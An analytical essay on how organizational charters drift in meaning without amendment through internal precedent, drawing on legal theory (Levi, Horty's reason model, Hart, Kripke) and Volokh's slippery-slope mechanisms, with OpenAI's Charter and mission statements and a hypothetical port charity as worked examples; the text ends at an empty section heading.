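# How an Unamended Charter Changes Meaning Through an Organization's Own Precedents

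## How a charter can change while its words stay the same

A charter is the founding text, including any mission statement or purpose clause, in which an organization states its purposes and the limits on what it may do. It can be a treaty, as at the World Bank, a certificate that a company files with a state, or a page of principles on a website. Charters tend to be short and general, so the people who work under one must repeatedly decide whether a particular loan, product or programme falls within it. This is interpretation, which means settling what the words permit or require when a plain reading leaves room for doubt.

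An organization can change its charter by formal amendment, which means altering the words through the procedure that the charter or the law prescribes, such as a vote of the members. It can also leave the words alone and read them differently. Suppose a charity exists "to relieve hardship among sailors", and one year its trustees decide that dockworkers are close enough to count. The next year someone asks about truck drivers who serve the docks, and the trustees consult their dockworker decision instead of going back to the word "sailors". That decision is now an internal precedent, which is an organization's own earlier decision about what its charter means that later decisions rely on. After a few more such decisions, the charity may be helping warehouse staff far inland, with its charter unamended.

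Interpretive drift is a gradual change in what people take an unamended text to permit or require. The term is neutral and covers both abuses of the text and sensible responses to circumstances its authors never saw.

A charter's wording always leaves some room for its meaning to change. The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, in a 2010 chapter on gradual institutional change, give several reasons. No rule is precise enough to cover every situation, and the people who write it cannot foresee the situations in which others will apply it. Rules also rest on unwritten assumptions, which can shift, and the people who enforce a rule are often not the people who designed it. Mahoney and Thelen think this ambiguity is permanent, whereas other scholars had expected it to shrink as organizations wrote their rules down more fully. Their view seems right for charters. Years of use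 may answer particular questions about a phrase like "benefit humanity" without making the phrase itself any less vague.

### Application, meaning and text

When an organization starts doing something new, it may have applied its charter's existing meaning to new facts, changed that meaning, or changed the text. The 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, helps distinguish these three cases.

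In that document OpenAI commits itself to providing public goods. It adds that this currently includes publishing most of its research, and that it expects safety and security concerns to reduce such publishing in future. So if OpenAI later withholds a paper because the contents are dangerous, it is applying an unchanged meaning to new facts. The Charter's authors even forecast the result. (Whether danger was the real reason for withholding the paper is a question about candour, and a separate one.)

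A changed meaning is harder to spot, as the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) shows. The Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a major investor, had its own definition, because Microsoft's rights to the technology were to lapse once AGI arrived. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the contract definition's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to a December 2024 press report, the contract treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and by Willison's reading they dropped the arrangement in April 2026.

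This was a change in a contract, and the parties to a contract can define a word however they like, so it doesn't show that OpenAI changed what it means by AGI. The Charter's meaning would have changed if OpenAI's board had used the profit test to decide whether one of its Charter commitments now applied. Nothing in Willison's chronology suggests that it did.

A changed text is the easy one: put two versions side by side and look.

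### OpenAI's edited mission and its unedited Charter

American charities report their mission to the Internal Revenue Service every year on a public form. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Catherina Gioino, Fortune, 2026) compares OpenAI's nine filings for 2016 to 2024. (The article lists six wordings, which makes five changes, not six.) At first, OpenAI's goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. The sentence about openness was gone by the 2020 filing. The 2022 and 2023 filings describe AI that "safely benefits humanity", still free of the need for a financial return. In the 2024 filing, the whole mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

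The edit clearly changed the text, but its effect on the meaning is disputed. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability writing in The Conversation (2026), takes the loss of "safely" and "unconstrained" as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. OpenAI's position, as Gioino quotes it, is that the words and the approach changed "to serve the same goal", which amounts to claiming that the meaning stayed the same.

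In OpenAI's favor, it still has safety obligations outside its mission statement. When it restructured in October 2025 into a nonprofit foundation and a for-profit company, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. Under that memorandum, The Conversation reports, a safety committee of the foundation's board can require measures that may include halting a release, and the company's board must consider only the mission when it decides safety and security questions. But the mission that board must consider no longer mentions safety. Ebrahim expects this to make the boards hard to hold to account, which seems right.

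The memorandum is a reminder that "charter" can also mean, more narrowly, a company's legal constitution. The 2018 OpenAI Charter is a charter in the broad sense, a public statement of purposes and limits. Neither that web page nor the tax form is the company's legal constitution. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the change, looks for the binding commitments in the corporate filings and in the memoranda, in which the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions.

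Unlike the tax filings, the Charter has not changed. OpenAI published it in April 2018, and Willison finds no change since at least March 2019, the date of an archived copy. In its most striking passage, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

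On 26 April 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set out five principles in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The mission sentence is essentially the Charter's, but the text mentions neither the Charter nor the promise to stop competing. The closest it comes is to say that Altman expects OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a much weaker commitment, because competitors can collaborate on a safety problem and still compete, whereas the 2018 promise was to stop competing and help another project succeed.

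In the Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Anna Desmarais (2026) compared the two documents and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. This goes further than the documents do, because leaving a promise out of a new statement does not repeal it in an old one. On 24 June 2026, two months after Altman's post, the Charter page still carried the promise in full and did not mention the new principles.

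OpenAI's other statements do not clarify how the two texts fit together. In a policy agenda of 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles" and did not name the Charter; the agenda was still online in late November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, states a "core belief" that AI should maximize human empowerment and leave people in control. Outsiders still quote the Charter. The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2026) opens *Public Good or Private Gain?* with the Charter's sentence that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A footnote there wrongly describes the Charter's goal as identical in wording to the one in OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption, an easy mistake to make with so many statements of purpose in circulation.

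Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change. That makes the silence about the 2018 promise awkward, because one sentence could confirm that the promise still holds, and an explanation is overdue if it doesn't.

The episode shows only that newer statements leave out one of the main commitments in the unamended charter. That does not by itself prove drift by precedent, for which one would want to see a series of decisions, each relying on the last. For example, the board might have concluded that a certain rival was not "value-aligned", then used that conclusion to rule out a second rival, and so on until no imaginable project could qualify. None of the documents above is a decision of that kind.

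### Drifted from what?

Anyone who says a charter has drifted is comparing its present reading with a baseline, and there are at least three possible baselines.

Original meaning is what the words communicated to informed readers when the organization adopted them. Expected application is narrower and covers only the particular results that the drafters thought the text would produce. When OpenAI adopted its Charter in 2018, it may well have had certain laboratories in mind as the safer project it would assist, but the words cover any project that fits the description, including one that did not exist then. The third possible baseline is the best present reading, the interpretation that makes most sense of the text's words and purposes as a careful reader judges them today. Under that baseline, a departure from the old reading may correct a mistake. Constitutional lawyers debate much the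 same choice, with originalists holding that meaning was fixed at adoption and living constitutionalists that it may develop without amendment.

A dispute in German labour law shows why the choice matters. In Germany, unions and employers bargain over wages for a whole industry. Works councils, which represent the employees of a single plant, may not renegotiate those wages unless the result is "to the benefit of the worker". This allows raises above the industry rate but not cuts. Thelen (2009) recounts in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies* that employers went to court with a new reading of the clause. They argued that when unemployment is high, a local deal that trades lower wages for job security benefits the worker. Some works councils sided with the employers. The industrial unions had won each time by the time Thelen wrote, but if the courts had accepted the employers'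 argument, would the clause have drifted?

The employers' reading would have departed badly from the rule's expected application. Thelen describes the rule as designed to shore up centralized bargaining, and their reading would have turned it into a means of breaking that bargaining up.

Judged by original meaning, whether the courts changed the rule depends on what informed readers first took "benefit" to mean. If they thought a local deal had to be better on every item separately, a deal with lower wages fails, and the courts changed the meaning. If they thought it had to be better on the whole, the courts only applied the old meaning to a labour market with fewer jobs.

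The best present reading depends on what one thinks the clause is for, so two judges could disagree about the same words and the same deal. A judge who thinks the clause protects the individual worker could defend the ruling by saying that a job at lower pay is better than no job, and that the strict reading had always been too rigid. Another, who thinks it protects the union's power to bargain for everyone, would call the ruling a betrayal of the clause.

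The claim that a charter has drifted is therefore incomplete until the speaker names a baseline. Two people with different baselines can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the charter has drifted. Each baseline also has a weakness. Original meaning requires evidence about how people once used words. Expected application depends on the drafters having agreed about what they expected, but Thelen points out that founding rules are often compromises, ambiguous almost by design. The best present reading has the most obvious weakness, because the interpreters whom critics accuse of drifting usually decide which reading is best.

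### Conversion, and where internal precedent fits

Political scientists call putting old rules to new uses "conversion." The term belongs to a scheme that Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen set out in 2005 and that Thelen later developed with Mahoney. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their book *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen complained that scholars kept classifying real changes as "minor adaptive adjustments" because they lacked the concepts to see them as anything more. Mahoney and Thelen define conversion as change in which the rules stay formally the same while people exploit existing ambiguities to interpret and enact them in new ways.

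*Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) uses the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 as its example. Congress passed the law amid concern about corporate collusion, to break up business trusts that were "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organizing was in restraint of trade.

The same scholars use "drift" differently, to describe a rule whose effects change because the world around it has changed and nobody updates the rule. Hacker and colleagues note that the American minimum wage loses value as prices rise because it is not indexed to inflation. This involves no reinterpretation, so interpretive drift, in the sense defined earlier, is much closer to what they call conversion. Their scheme also includes displacement, where new rules replace old ones, and layering, where new rules are added to or alongside the old. OpenAI's five principles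 beside its Charter look like layering. The fit is imperfect, since Mahoney and Thelen associate layering with challengers who lack the power to change the original rules, and OpenAI's leaders can presumably edit the Charter, though the embarrassment of deleting a safety promise might stop them.

Conversion and interpretive drift are not quite the same either. In this literature, conversion means that somebody redeploys a rule on purpose. A charter can drift without anyone intending it, as the sailors' charity did, through a series of decisions that each seemed modest to the people making them. The baselines for judging change also differ. Hacker and colleagues define conversion by departure from a rule's original intent, which is nearer to expected application than to original meaning. A lawyer who thinks "restraint of trade" was always broad enough to cover a union could therefore agree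 that corporations converted the Sherman Act and still deny that its meaning changed.

Conversion can happen without any internal precedent. Mahoney and Thelen cite the YMCA, where new leaders redirected a mainly religious mission towards community work over a long period. They also cite the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in 1964 with deliberately weak powers. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts' expansive reading of the law produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. The authority for that reading came from outside the agency.

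Rules can also change meaning through internal precedent, as in Mahoney and Thelen's example of the US Congress. They draw on Adam Sheingate's study of three episodes in which members applied ambiguous procedural rules in new ways and established those applications as precedents, with large effects on the power of the Speaker and of minorities in the chamber. The members who had to follow the rules also decided what they meant.

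## How one decision alters what the charter permits next

Judges have changed rules through precedent for centuries, and legal theorists have explained in some detail how they do it. Most of this work concerns the common law, the part of English and American law that judges build from decided cases rather than statutes. In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), the law professor Edward Levi described the method as reasoning by example. A judge notices that a new case resembles an old one, states the rule that the old case seems to contain, and applies it to the new one.

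The rule can change at the second step. The judge has to word it to fit both cases, and the result may not be the rule the earlier judge had in mind. Levi did not think the earlier judge's wording was binding. He wrote that common law rules "change from case to case and are remade with each case", a line the philosopher John Horty (2025) quotes in *The Logic of Precedent*.

Levi's main example is the phrase "inherently dangerous", whose history starts with a rule about contracts. In Winterbottom v. Wright (1842), an English court rejected a claim by a mail-coach driver who had been hurt when the coach broke down. The contractor responsible for the coach had made his contract with the Postmaster General, and *Reason and Precedent in the Law* explains that a contract could create rights only for the parties to it. American courts followed the decision, which protected careless manufacturers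 who sold through dealers.

Ten years later a New York woman took belladonna, a poison, from a jar that the supplier had mislabelled as dandelion extract. The jar had reached her through a druggist, so she had no contract with the supplier, and by the logic of Winterbottom she should have lost. In Thomas v. Winchester (1852), New York's highest court let her recover damages, reasoning that mislabelling a poison puts human life in imminent danger.

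The poison case made an exception for dangerous things, and for the next sixty years injured people argued that it covered whatever had injured them. The New York court refused to apply it to the balance wheel of a circular saw (1870) and a steam boiler (1873), but applied it to a 90-foot scaffold (1882) and a restaurant's coffee urn (1909). It is hard to define danger in a way that includes the urn and excludes the boiler. MacPherson v. Buick (1916) concerned a car whose wheel had defective wooden spokes. Buick argued that the exception was for poisons, explosives and weapons, things whose normal function is to do harm. Judge Benjamin Cardozo answered that whatever the rule in the poison case may once have been, "it has no longer that restricted meaning", and pointed to the scaffold and the urn. A thing now counted as dangerous if it was reasonably certain to endanger people when negligently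 made, so the exception covered more or less everything the original rule had.

Levi described three stages in how courts use a phrase. They search for it, then treat it as fixed and sort new things in or out of it, and finally drop it when the sorting has gone so far that the phrase no longer helps. The last stage is harder to reach with a charter, because words like "residents" or "poverty" stay in the text even after they have stopped affecting decisions. But an organization can also go back to that text. Levi thought that a written constitution lets judges disregard the earlier cases and start again from the document, which they can't do under pure case law.

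### The reason model

Levi's account explains how a rule changes but is vague about how much an old decision limits a new one. Horty addresses this with the reason model, which builds on work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. In this model, a case consists of the factors present (facts that count for one side or the other), the outcome, and the stated reason, which is the factor or factors the decision-maker cited for the winning side. The decision-maker thereby ranks the stated reason above all the factors for the losing side in that case. Later decision-makers can decide as they like as long as their rankings don't contradict earlier ones.

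The law lecturer Robert Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives an example of how one ruling limits the next. An airline refuses to let a passenger bring a crocodile on board, and a court holds that this was not discrimination because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk. The crocodile was restrained by a leash or cage, which counted in the passenger's favor, so the court has ranked the risk above the restraint. A later passenger has a dog that is also restrained and also a risk, but is an assistance animal. The court can't use the restraint as its reason to rule for this passenger, since that would reverse the ranking, but it can use the dog's status as an assistance animal, a factor that was absent from the crocodile case and that nobody has yet ranked against anything.

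A case is a triple $(X, R, s)$, where $X$ is the set of factors, $R$ is the stated reason and $s$ is the winning side. Every factor in $R$ must belong to $X$ and favour $s$. The case establishes that $V$ outweighs $U$, written $U < V$, for every set $U$ of losing-side factors in $X$ and every set $V$ of winning-side factors that contains $R$. A body of cases is inconsistent if it yields both $U < V$ and $V < U$ for some $U$ and $V$. A new decision is permissible if adding it to a consistent body of cases keeps that body consistent. An outcome is required if every available reason for the opposite outcome would make the body inconsistent.

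A decision governs more later cases when its stated reason includes fewer facts, because more cases will share all of them. For example, "the dog was an assistance animal" applies to more cases than "the dog was an assistance animal and was on a leash".

How broadly the reason applies can be just as important, and judges often leave that unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The manufacturer was liable, but the reason could be that it made a beverage, that it made something people consume, or that it made an article for human use. Lawyers have to work out which reason applies from the judgment as a whole, and sometimes they can't.

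### Rewriting a rule or weighing reasons

Many legal theorists prefer to describe precedent in terms of rules. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed this view, in which the first decision lays down a rule. A later court rewrites that rule when it distinguishes the case, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ in a way that matters.

Horty explains the idea with a household example. A mother lets her daughter stay up and watch television because the girl is now nine, which seems to create a rule for children nine and older. The next night, the father refuses to let their twelve-year-old son stay up because he hasn't done his homework. The father's decision changes the rule, which now covers children nine and older unless they have failed to do their homework.

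Raz, drawing on the legal historian A. W. B. Simpson, argued that a rule still binds the later courts that can rewrite it, because they may only add restrictions and the narrower rule must still produce the old result. So the father couldn't have replaced the rule with "girls may stay up", because that would let a seven-year-old girl stay up when the old rule didn't. He also couldn't have restricted it to children who had finished their dinner, because the daughter hadn't finished hers.

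The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties for this account. Overruling a case changes the law, but lawyers do not usually think that distinguishing one does. It is also unclear why judges should be able to amend rules in exactly this odd way. In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), Lamond argues instead that a precedent does not create a rule, but is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct.

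This disagreement does not affect which decisions are permitted next. Horty proves in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, and again in the book, that Raz's restrictions on rewriting are equivalent to the reason model. The two accounts still describe the history differently. On Raz's account, an organization that distinguishes its own precedent has amended an unwritten rule, while on Lamond's it has weighed a new set of reasons and left the earlier weighing alone. Lamond's version seems closer to what trustees think they are doing when they approve a grant.

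A charter comes to permit more when people apply an earlier approval to a case they could have distinguished. Mullins notes that applying a precedent this way broadens its effect. Distinguishing the case would have narrowed the approval instead.

### A charity by the port

Suppose a charity's charter states its purpose as "to relieve poverty among the residents of the port". The trustees follow their own earlier decisions, though no court makes them and they could overrule a decision they regretted. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, institutions often treat past decisions as binding whether or not they still think them right, which individuals rarely do. When precedent leaves the trustees a choice, they follow the earlier decision that most resembles the new request, or the charter if there is no earlier decision.

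These factors count in favour of a grant:

- **H**: the people who benefit have their homes in the port.
- **W**: they work in the port.
- **L**: the grant protects their livelihoods.

And these count against:

- **N**: the people who benefit are not poor now.
- **O**: they live outside the port.
- **B**: the money goes to a business.
- **A**: the business could afford to pay for itself.

The docks are switching to cranes, and dockers without a crane licence will lose their jobs. Some dockers who live in the port ask the charity to pay for a licence course. They still earn decent wages, so they aren't poor, but the trustees reason that preventing poverty is a way of relieving it. The trustees agree to pay and write down their reason, "because this protects the livelihoods of people who work in the port". They don't write that these dockers also live there, because nobody disputes it.

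Next, dockers who drive in from a village up the coast ask for the same course. The trustees can't refuse them for not being poor, because the first decision ranked poverty below the stated reason. They could refuse them for living elsewhere, but the course and the threat of redundancy are the same, and these dockers pay.

Then a ship-repair yard in the port asks for money to retrain its welders, who commute from the same village. The trustees' only remaining ground for refusal is that the money would go to a business. They decide that the yard is just a convenient way to reach the welders.

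A large, profitable engineering company buys the yard and says it will close the welding shop unless the charity helps pay for new machines. The trustees could point out that the company can afford them, but they have already invested in those welders. They pay, and this time the only reason they record in the minutes is that the grant "protects livelihoods".

Finally, the company asks for the same help with a factory it owns sixty miles inland, where jobs are also at risk.

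| Request | For | Against | Stated reason | Ranking it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Course for dockers living in the port | H, W, L | N | W+L | N < W+L |
| 2. Course for dockers from the village | W, L | N, O | W+L | N+O < W+L |
| 3. Retraining at the yard | W, L | N, O, B | W+L | N+O+B < W+L |
| 4. Machines for the yard | W, L | N, O, B, A | L | N+O+B+A < L |
| 5. Machines for the inland factory | L | N, O, B, A | L | none |

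(W+L means both factors together. A ranking of N+O below something also ranks N and O below it separately.)

The trustees have to pay for the factory's machines, because any refusal would rest on some combination of N, O, B and A, and the fourth decision ranked all of those below L. Someone who had read only the charter would have readily refused, since the charity is for the poor of the port, while the factory is inland, belongs to a profitable company, and employs people who are not poor and neither live nor work in the port.

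But precedent forced only the fifth decision. In decisions 2, 3 and 4, the trustees still had one ground for refusal, and each time they gave it up. The fifth was forced because they had left a few words out of the minutes of the fourth. If they had again written "people who work in the port", they would have been free to refuse the factory.

### The same requests in reverse

Suppose the letters arrive in the opposite order. The trustees have no precedents when the company asks for help with its inland factory, so they look at the charter. They see the word "poverty" and refuse, because the factory's workers aren't poor. The request for the yard's machines comes next. It looks much like the factory's, so they refuse it for the same reason.

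| Request | Could they still have paid? | Stated reason for refusing | Ranking it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines for the inland factory | Yes | N | L < N |
| 2. Machines for the yard | Yes, if the reason included W | N | W+L < N |
| 3. Retraining at the yard | No | N | none |
| 4. Course for dockers from the village | No | N | none |
| 5. Course for dockers living in the port | Yes, if the reason included H | N | H+W+L < N |

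All five requests fail, though the trustees, their habits and the facts are the same as before. The trustees refuse even the dockers who live in the port, whose request they found easiest to approve when it came first. This time they could have approved it only by mentioning where the dockers live. The reason they gave in the first sequence, that the course protects the livelihoods of people who work in the port, would now contradict their refusal of the yard's machines.

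The order in which requests arrive matters because each free decision leaves the trustees less freedom later, and their habit of following the nearest precedent determines how they use what remains. Without that habit, their decisions would depend less on order, but a board that would have refused the factory if asked first might still be bound to approve it if asked last. Order doesn't affect the test of consistency itself, which applies to the whole set of cases at once.

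### Ways out

The trustees could have avoided paying for the factory's machines in two ways without openly overruling anything. Both suggest the model is less strict than it first appears.

The trustees could have added to their list of factors. "These people have no connection with the port" sounds like an excellent reason to refuse, and no earlier decision had ranked it. Formally, though, this turns the absence of a factor in favour into a factor against, which Mullins warns is not always sound. In a trade secrets dispute, for example, bribing a rival's employee counts against a company, but not having bribed anyone doesn't count in its favour. For the port charity the move seems sensible. Still, it means that precedents bind the trustees only relative to a list of factors that the trustees themselves write.

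The trustees could also have reinterpreted the fourth decision. The welders at the yard did work in the port, so the trustees might say that the real reason was W+L, whatever reason the minutes recorded. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and proves that, without limits on it, the reason model reduces to the weaker result model. Under the result model, an old decision binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning that it has every factor that favoured that side before and no new ones against it. The inland factory lacks W, so the trustees could refuse.

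Real courts reread precedents in this way. Mullins gives the example of an old English doctrine that stopped employees from suing their employer over injuries caused by a fellow employee. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by rereading the precedents as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity. Horty regards such rereading as overruling in disguise. Mullins also considers it a kind of overruling, though a constrained one, and defends the reason model by proposing further limits on when rereading is acceptable.

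This power could both help and hurt an organization worried about drift. It would let the trustees stop at the factory, but also escape a limit they had set. In the reversed sequence, they could reread the refusal of the yard's machines as resting on all four objections together, and then pay for the welders' retraining after all.

### Why the words of the charter are not enough

Continuing to read the charter would have helped the trustees with the factory, but it wouldn't have settled the first request. The charter's one sentence doesn't specify whether a docker who is about to lose a job is poor, or whether preventing poverty counts as relieving it.

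The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that every general rule has this problem. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he borrowed the term "open texture" from Friedrich Waismann, who used it for the possibility that even a precise-looking word will meet a case nobody foresaw. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers cars, but people can argue about roller skates and toy cars. As *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* explains, Hart wanted to know how far legislation and precedent can guide conduct before something has to supplement them. He listed two handicaps for anyone trying to regulate the future, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim" (quoted in Caputo 2026, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*). The port charity's founders had both. They didn't know about the cranes, and they may never have asked themselves whether they wanted to fight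 poverty or look after the port.

A precedent that settles a borderline case, then, need not be a mistake about what the word means. *Reasoning with Slippery Predicates* argues that competent speakers can go either way on some borderline cases, and that what the word covers shifts as they do. They are also bound by a principle of tolerance, roughly that one shouldn't treat two nearly identical cases differently at the same time. The first decision fits this account well, and tolerance clearly influenced the second. But this open texture explains only how the chain of precedents could start, not how it reached factory workers sixty miles away, whom no competent speaker would count among the residents of the port.

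Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so the answer should be 5. Every sum the person has done fits both functions. The instructions they were following don't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret those too. Kripke finds a solution in Wittgenstein, on which no fact about the individual settles which function they meant, and we call an answer correct when it agrees with the answers the community gives.

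Many philosophers deny that this is what Wittgenstein meant. The argument also doesn't explain drift by itself, because it applies to addition as much as to "residents", and arithmetic doesn't drift. Kripke's sceptic shows that past decisions never logically dictate the next one. To explain why some words keep their meaning and others don't, we have to look at how widely people agree and how often outsiders check them. Millions of people would notice if someone started adding by a different rule. Perhaps seven people apply the port charity's charter, and if they all learned what it means from the same minutes, their agreement isn't much of a check.

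The Edinburgh sociologists of science Barry Barnes and David Bloor hold a related view called finitism. In this view, people learn a word from a finite number of examples. They apply it to a new thing when they judge that thing similar enough to the examples so far, and it then becomes another example. In *Scientific Knowledge* (1996), written with John Henry, they conclude that successive applications of a term are not independent of one another and that no application is beyond revision. The first claim describes the port charity almost exactly, but the second is harder to accept, because if no use of "residents" is ever simply wrong, nobody can say that the trustees had misread their charter by the end, only that a later board might see it differently.

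Hart would not have gone so far. He thought a word has a core of settled meaning as well as an uncertain fringe, and that the core constrains people. The reversed sequence supports him, since the trustees who opened the charter first had no trouble refusing the factory. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, thinks Hart still conceded too much. Hart held that open texture makes legal rules necessarily defeasible, meaning open to exceptions that nobody has listed in advance, and Schauer argues that this does not follow. The port charity's trustees chose to treat living elsewhere as one factor among several. If Schauer is right, nothing in the nature of language stopped them from treating "residents" as a strict requirement and turning away the dockers from the village, however hard their luck.

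So clear cases do constrain later decisions, provided that somebody compares the new request with them and not just with the last decision. In both examples, the clear inclusions held up better than the clear exclusions. Mislabelled poison remained in the category of dangerous things from 1852 to 1916, while things once excluded from that category came to be included. A destitute family living on the quay could have got help from the port charity at any point in the first sequence. A charter can therefore expand a long way without anyone rejecting a case it clearly covers, because all the change happens among the cases it once clearly excluded. Trustees will miss this change if they test their reading only on the people they are obviously meant to help.

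## Why successive decisions tend to move in one direction

Mistakes in applying a charter need not all go in the same direction. Trustees who are too generous one year might be too strict the next. Suppose each decision is equally likely to widen or narrow the reading of the charter by one step. After 100 decisions, the reading will typically be about 10 steps from where it began, because most of the steps cancel, and it is as likely to be narrower as wider. If each decision instead has a 60% chance of widening the reading, the expected result is 20 steps wider after 100 decisions and 200 steps wider after 1,000, whereas equal odds would typically move it about 32 steps in 1,000 decisions.

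A small shift in a charter's meaning may be due to chance, but a long series of shifts in the same direction needs an explanation. Part of the explanation is that something makes decisions more likely to widen the charter's meaning than to narrow it. The rest is that later decision-makers don't keep going back to the text, which would correct most of the effect of this bias.

### Who asks, and who asks again

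Everyone who wrote to the port charity wanted money, and nobody wrote to ask whether the trustees had been too generous to the welders.

Precedents can widen a charter's meaning even if the trustees have no leaning either way. Suppose 100 requests arrive, all slightly outside the charter, and the trustees misjudge ten. Each mistake is a grant they should have refused, and each can serve as a precedent for the next. They are unlikely to make the opposite mistake of refusing someone the charter covers, because those requests are mostly easy to judge and cause no argument. In this example, no mistaken refusals offset the ten mistaken grants.

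Some early scholars of law and economics hoped that the common law would work like a competitive market, with precedents converging on efficient rules (roughly, rules that leave people as well off overall as possible) without anyone planning it. Talley's *Precedential Cascades* sets out the objections. Judges do not suffer for a bad rule as a firm suffers for a bad product. The people who litigate may also be unrepresentative of everyone the rule affects, in which case judges have little chance of finding the efficient rule even if they want to. Zywicki's *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law* argues that growing pressure from rent-seekers, people who use the law to gain at others' expense, has pushed the common law off its earlier path toward efficiency in recent decades. The trustees hear only from the applicant, whereas a court at least hears from an opponent.

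Refused applicants can also try again. If the trustees would approve a borderline request one time in five, and they judge each attempt afresh, the chance that they approve it at least once in ten attempts is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. After that approval, the applicant stops asking and other people start citing it.

The logic of precedent doesn't require this asymmetry. When the port charity's requests arrived in reverse order, its refusals constrained the trustees as much as its approvals had. But that example assumed the trustees treated their precedents as binding. *Precedent as Permission*, a law review article mainly about the US Supreme Court, distinguishes a precedent's power to permit a decision from its power to rule out the alternatives. A precedent that only permits a decision is still useful to a judge. A judge short of time can follow it to reach a good enough answer quickly,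 and a judge under political pressure can defend the decision by saying that it only follows precedent.

In an organization whose precedents permit but do not bind, an earlier refusal doesn't prevent a later approval, and any official who wants to approve again can defend the decision by citing a single earlier approval. An official who wants to refuse can also defend that decision, but has to do so each time the request comes back.

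### People and money committed to the last decision

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. He examines the ways this can happen, several of which don't involve precedent.

In his main example, a city considers putting video cameras on its street lamps. A fifth of voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras only if the police recycle the tapes quickly and don't add face recognition, and three-fifths want the full system. But 30% of the people in the second and third groups think cameras cost too much. Suppose a change in the law needs 55% of the vote. A proposal for the full system fails with 42%, but a proposal for the limited one passes with 56%. A few years later the cameras are installed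 and paid for, so nobody objects to the cost, and the full system passes with 60%. The voters who wanted limited surveillance have helped bring about the result they liked least. The city won't remove the cameras, because the people who objected to the expense now want to get some use out of them.

This depends on a particular mix of voters. Suppose 30% want no cameras, 40% want the limited system and 30% want the full one, and everyone prefers the middle to the opposite extreme. The moderates can then vote with the full system's supporters to install cameras and with the opponents of cameras to block expansion. Volokh's slope occurs only if some voters rank the middle option last. This preference is fairly common once an organization has spent money. If the port charity built a training centre for dockers and half the desks stood empty, trustees who had opposed building it might be the first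 to suggest admitting other people to fill them.

Outsiders also make commitments that depend on earlier decisions. The economic history article *Path Dependence* describes how the Stephenson railway gauge spread. New railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred a different one, and existing railways were reluctant to convert unless their neighbours did. *Path Dependence and Legal Development* makes a similar point about legal rules, which are harder to change when many other parts of the law depend on them. A ruling on a charter likewise becomes harder to reverse as people sign contracts and take jobs because of it. This favours broader readings of the charter, because a grant leaves behind a workshop that would suffer if the trustees changed their minds, while a refusal usually leaves nothing comparable.

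Volokh points out that when a legislature creates a benefit programme, it creates recipients and officials with a stake in the programme's growth. They can push, perhaps sincerely, for an expansion that the legislature would never have accepted at the start. A decision can also change the majority without changing anyone's mind. Volokh imagines an electorate divided equally between gun owners, who oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, and non-owners, who favour it by 75 to 25. The ban loses, with 52.5% against. Then a law makes guns harder to buy, and over the years owners shrink to 40% of voters. Opposition falls to 47%, though opinion within each group is unchanged. Similarly, a charity that starts retraining welders and then recruits its managers from that programme could end up with a majority in favour of more retraining, even if no manager has changed their mind.

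These mechanisms can also narrow a mandate. Officials who are blamed for what they approve, but never for what they refuse, have a reason to read their powers strictly. Volokh accepts that a first step may sometimes make the second less likely, and he says that the subject "cries out for empirical research". He shows that each route is possible and under what conditions, but his figures are hypothetical, and he did not look closely at administrative decisions, the closest parallel in his article to an organization reading its own charter.

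### Why later deciders do not correct the course

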